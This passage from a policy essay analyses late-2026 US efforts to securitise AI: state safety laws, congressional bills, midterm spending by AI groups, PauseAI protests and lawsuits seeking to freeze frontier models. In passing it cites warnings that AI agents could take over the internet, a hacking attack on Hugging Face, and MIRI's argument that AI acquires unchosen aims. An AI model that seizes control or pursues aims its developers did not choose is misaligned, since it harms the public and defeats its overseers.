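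The obstacles that Leicht identified also mattered. Private investors kept paying for AI development, and prominent technology figures persuaded Trump to cancel the signing in May. But Leicht had said that an external shock could overcome these obstacles, and Mythos seems to have been one. By his own definition, AI was more securitised at the end of 2026 than when he wrote:

| Measure | Security officials who gained or used influence | What they could compel |
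|---|---|---|
| Screening of models, June 2026 | The director of the NSA and other agencies | Nothing, because developers choose whether to take part |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | The National Security Council, alongside the Treasury | Licences for some chip sellers and foreign data centres |
| Action against Anthropic, from February 2026 | The defence secretary | The loss of government business, until a judge intervened |

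His theory of a self-fulfilling prophecy has less support. Trump's officials acted after companies had built models that were very good at hacking, and those models would have worried them even if nobody had predicted a government takeover. Pimpale mentions in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, publicly recommended "Situational Awareness", so the essay did reach people close to power. Showing that it changed policy would require finding its arguments in officials' drafts or memos.

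Leicht also overstated how hard such policies are to reverse, at least for export controls. In less than two years, American officials issued the Diffusion Rule, abandoned it, offered China better chips and then restricted the renting of chips abroad. His fear of secrecy was better founded, because the government's test for dangerous models is classified.

The United States had still not securitised AI by the Copenhagen School's stricter definition, which requires an issue to be treated as a threat to survival. Trump offered to sell advanced chips to China, his country's main rival, for a share of the revenue, which a president would be unlikely to do if he thought the chips would decide whether his country survived. His government accepted that hackers and China were dangerous, and dealt with both mainly through testing and trade rules. Neither the June order nor the November chip rule required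 American companies to slow down or to prove that they could control the AI they were building.

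## Advocates' turn to legislation, coalitions, protest and the courts

Some advocates took their case to defence officials, while others tried legislatures, voters, street protests and courts. The Center for AI Safety did some of both. Its 2023 extinction statement had proposed no measures. A year later its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored a California bill that set out detailed duties for AI companies. The group still warned of catastrophe, but it was now addressing legislators who could vote on a specific measure.

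### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered only the largest and most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the state Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House, thought it would hurt innovation.

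Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. On Salter's questions about success, Newsom accepted that there was a threat of catastrophe, though not of extinction, but rejected the proposed remedy.

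After the veto, the sponsors of SB 1047 promised to keep working on AI safety laws (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing the risks of their most advanced models and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who reveal major dangers and sets civil penalties for companies that break the rules. The governor's office calls these duties "commonsense guardrails" that will also help innovation (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

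SB 53, which Newsom signed, requires much less of the largest developers than SB 1047, which he vetoed. It has no shutdown requirement, and each company writes its own safety plan. These lighter requirements explain why he signed it better than his stated reasons for the veto do, because SB 53 also singles out the largest developers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar shift from liability towards transparency in several state bills, and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

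### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before the governor signed it. The version the legislature passed would have required large AI companies to make sure their models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties, or of losses above $1 billion, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of the California law. Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains, and she signed the result on 19 December 2025. Eight days earlier, President Trump had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

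In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require outside auditors to check every year whether large developers follow their safety plans. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the state House, compared it to the safeguards governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel. Anthropic supported the bill and sent people to the signing. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) cites an estimate by lawmakers that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so companies may find it simplest to follow the same rules everywhere.

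These laws are a good example of risk-based securitisation. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk partly by the chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A legislator can vote for rules to reduce that risk without believing that AI threatens human survival. But precautions can take effect slowly. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits and most other duties. Amodei's warning about agents that could take over the internet concerned an earlier period, the months before October 2027.

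Ruzicka asked whether a failed securitising move can help a later one succeed. The evidence that it can is unusually good here, because one can trace the people and the wording from bill to bill. Wiener wrote both California bills, Hochul copied the second, and Illinois legislators modelled theirs on the California and New York laws. Events also helped advocates. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, credits Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 with a remarkable change of attitude in Washington. But governors had signed the first two laws months earlier, so those laws more likely came from the persistence of advocates and a few legislators, who won mostly disclosure rules.

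### Three proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Analysts cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) say its safety rules appear to draw on the state laws. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

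This put safety groups in an awkward position, because a federal law could have undone the state laws they had just won. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed overriding the states. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would still do more harm than good as written.

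The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte calls a "risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the package had reached the House floor by 17 September.

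Other members of Congress wanted stronger measures. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists a bill that would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems. It also describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Their summary defined superintelligent AI partly as AI capable of overthrowing the US government, so they appealed to concern for the nation's survival as well as humanity's.

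*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders |
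| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for in September. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and, in effect, forbid AI research that runs without people. Those would be drastic powers over a private industry, although the sponsors would give them to a regulator working under ordinary law. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

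None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so safety groups have avoided the trade they disliked in June, but they may have lost Republican votes as a result. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, though Trahan was still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call it bipartisan (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but only one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, backs it. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they will still need 60 Senate votes for most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

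### Money in the 2026 midterms

Maloy had received help from Public First, a political funding group that backs candidates who want stricter AI rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A rival network, Leading the Future, wants lighter federal rules. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

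The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future put $8 million into defeating him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to help him, almost a quarter of its total, and he lost. But employees at OpenAI objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That article also gives the results in November:

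| Group | Spending | Candidates for Congress it backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races still undecided |

Comparing the two success rates would be misleading, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. It is more informative to look at who was elected. Public First helped to elect Wiener, who knows more than almost anyone about getting an AI safety bill past a reluctant governor, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of AI legislation in Colorado. Colorado's law mostly concerns unfair automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit, so Rutinel may have different priorities in Congress from Wiener's.

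The results are weak evidence of whether voters accept that AI could kill everyone, because many of the advertisements did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that repeated Trump's praise of Maloy and another that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act does not prove that money changed her mind, because she had already introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks, which is probably one reason Public First chose her. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, but he still came out in favour of state AI rules.

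Advocates also weaken their case when they accept a company's money. Campaign finance reformers do not distinguish much between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and investors that had given more than $180 million to get the policies they prefer. Trump and his advisers had dismissed the September call as self-interested, and a voter who learns who paid for Public First's advertisements could see them the same way.

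By the autumn, open support from the AI industry had become a liability. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Many Democrats won by campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler cite the races for Texas governor and Ohio senator in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; companies are building many data centres in both states. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centre construction. Those votes could make it harder for companies to expand, but they do not control how companies train their models elsewhere.

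### Coalitions built on jobs and other present harms

PauseAI, a volunteer movement founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its leaders came to think they needed a different audience. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians who already believe the warning still do nothing if no voters press them, and they do not expect a better briefing to change that. By contrast, PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes the core problem in politics as a lack of information and emotional understanding.

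Da Rui and Fournes want to organise people into a constituency that politicians can see and count. They also changed which threat people hear about first. A campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with job losses and moves on to catastrophe. In London that February, PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes. About 300 people marched, with the two groups equally represented, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

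The Future of Life Institute made a similar change the next month with its Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its earlier letters had relied heavily on the names of scientists, while the declaration came from a broad coalition.

Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement needs "normies", or ordinary people, because AI safety has been the business of a small, closed circle. For years, researchers, executives and policymakers talked mostly to one another, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race. Industry lobbyists, populist politicians and angry individuals then filled the gap. The article suggests that fears about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to take the risk of extinction seriously too. Alex McCoy of the group Humans First says that people who talk about these problems may well also "believe in Skynet",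 the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

PauseAI is a small movement even by its own figures, which come from an appeal for donations, so its leaders had reason to choose flattering ones. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and its French branch had more than 100 paying members. It had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, under 1 percent of what Public First spent on one election, and expected to run out of money in October. It has persuaded individual politicians to speak up, but no government has adopted its demand.

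A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, estimated that about half of new members are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Da Rui and Fournes try to prevent drift with a charter, shared messages, and a licence for the PauseAI name that the central organisation can withdraw. They also report that people who joined the London march because of present harms came to support a pause by the end of the day. But they give no count, and people who choose to march against AI companies are probably easier to persuade than most voters.

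### Whether to talk about extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and harm the cause of safety. They do not think AI is safe, and they consider Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. They want governments to spend far more on protection against pandemics and cyberattacks. They think AI worsens existing weaknesses in society and that governments should fix those weaknesses directly.

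Narayanan and Kapoor, like Transformer, think that most people worry about AI but don't make it their top concern. They cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important problem. But they want advocates to give up the larger worry about AI, while Transformer wants everyday worries to lead people to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the attack on Hugging Face, a real event, received far less attention than Jacob Coxon's prediction that AI could kill everyone. This is awkward for their argument, because an advocate could reasonably conclude that talk of extinction works. They reply that attention may not lead to better policy, and the laws passed so far give them some support. None of the three state laws requires anyone to accept that AI could cause extinction, and all three came before Coxon's resignation. A ban on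 superintelligence, the request that depended most on extinction, has not become law anywhere.

Many people who expect extinction think it would be dishonest to talk about something else. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a June 2025 essay that advocates should say plainly what they believe, including to politicians. His colleague Aaron Scher did so on TVW, telling viewers in Washington state that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". Da Rui and Fournes argue on more practical grounds that a movement needs one clear demand because it cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies.

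The charge of dishonesty is fair if campaigners hide their real aim, but not if they state it and work with people who want the same measure for other reasons. For example, a trade unionist and someone who fears human extinction from AI can both support outside audits without misleading anyone.

The worry that a diluted message is useless is more serious, but whether it holds depends on the law in question. Audits of the most advanced models could help prevent a catastrophe, whereas rules on chatbots for children would not, even if they are popular. Valerie Foushee, one of the main recipients of Public First's money, promised after her election to regulate chatbots and to pursue wider rules on transparency and technical standards. Safety advocates do not yet know which of these promises she will spend her time on.

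### Calls for a ban

MIRI moved in the opposite direction from the coalition builders. In 2016 it had called the White House's modest interest in AI research "very promising". In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of its own research, because it no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time. It still warned of the same threat, but it now called for an international halt rather than research, and addressed politicians and the public rather than specialists.

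Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, explained this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that modern AI systems acquire aims their developers did not choose, that nobody knows how to correct this, and that a superintelligent system with such aims would kill everyone. They therefore want a treaty that bars all countries from building one, with states using force to uphold it if necessary. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* lists the book among the few recent attempts to explain the danger to ordinary readers.

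This is a complete securitising move, pairing a threat to survival with an extraordinary measure. It is also hard for a government to accept in part. A minister who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the book is right can justify tests and audits, but will struggle to justify threatening another country's data centres. Sanders and Casar's plan for a permanent American ban is the closest anyone in Congress has come to the book's proposal. They had announced the bill but not yet introduced it by mid-September 2026.

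In September 2025 three activists began hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices, Guido Reichstadter at Anthropic in San Francisco and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet at Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive only for a commitment to stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same. The strikes ended within weeks, and both companies kept developing AI.

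Protesters made a similar conditional demand in San Francisco in March 2026, at a rally called Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office. Six months later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for companies to slow down together. Nothing suggests that the protesters persuaded them, since Anthropic's Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of recent progress as his reasons.

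PauseAI's protests are growing, but only a handful of people came to the first one, in May 2023. *One year of PauseAI UK* includes a hopeful scenario in which attendance doubles every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a pause. Starting from the 300 people who protested in London in February 2026, that would take nearly 12 doublings, or until about the end of 2032. One reader of it doubted that this would be soon enough, supposing that AI might surpass people in early 2029. By then, the same growth rate would have produced a march of about 10,000.

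On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Da Rui and Fournes list association with violence among the main dangers to their movement, and their policy is to publicly dissociate PauseAI from anyone who advocates violence.

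Not everyone who protests against AI companies shares PauseAI's concerns. In November, police arrested five people who had blocked an entrance to Anthropic's New York offices. *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, in Tom's Guide, reports that they came from climate and community groups and feared that Anthropic's sale of shares could contribute to an economic crash. They could be allies against the company, but a safer AI model would not address their fears about the economy.

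### Asking a judge to stop development

Courts are an attractive audience for people who have failed elsewhere, because a judge has to rule on a case even if the subject is unpopular. One campaigner in Hawaii sued OpenAI in 2025 after his bills for a state Office of AI Safety failed in the legislature. He writes in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he asked a federal court to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it could show that they were safe.

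A much larger case began on 12 November 2026, when four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The alliance had argued over the federal bill that summer, and the Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so the plaintiffs also formed the kind of coalition Transformer had recommended.

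According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, the plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best current one. The organisers of the 2023 pause letter made a very similar request, for no systems more powerful than GPT-4. They could only ask companies to comply, whereas a court can punish a company that ignores its order.

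California forbids unfair business practices, and the plaintiffs argue that endangering the public with systems a company cannot control is unfair. They add that the companies are creating a public nuisance and interfering with other people's computers, and cite the attack on Hugging Face. They also rely on a state law that prevents developers from escaping responsibility by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Private groups can sue under the unfair practices law only if they have lost money or property, so the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI.

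The most effective part of the complaint may be its quotations from the AI industry, because a company would find it awkward to call fears of catastrophe science fiction when its own chief executive has voiced them. The plaintiffs quote Amodei and Musk on the possible destruction of civilisation, and a financial filing in which Anthropic acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

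The measure the plaintiffs want is extraordinary, but they are asking for it through consumer law, without declaring an emergency. The Copenhagen School expects a speaker who wants exceptional measures to claim the right to break ordinary rules, whereas these plaintiffs argue that the ordinary rules already forbid what the companies are doing. If they won, it would be hard to call the result securitisation in the usual sense, because the judge could rule for them on the basis of past attacks on computers without deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

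State governments have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states asked for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Those suits began mostly over harm to children and other users, and they show how complaints about present dangers can grow into demands about future ones, as advocates of a wider coalition hope. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models, but it had its own security reasons for the pause.

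Florida's request was still pending in November. A judge may accept much of the evidence in these cases and still hesitate to halt a large industry, especially since an order against American companies would not bind Chinese ones. OpenAI has also told the court in Hawaii that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president, an argument that could end such cases early. If other judges agree, the plaintiffs will have to go back to Congress and the president, who have so far refused them.
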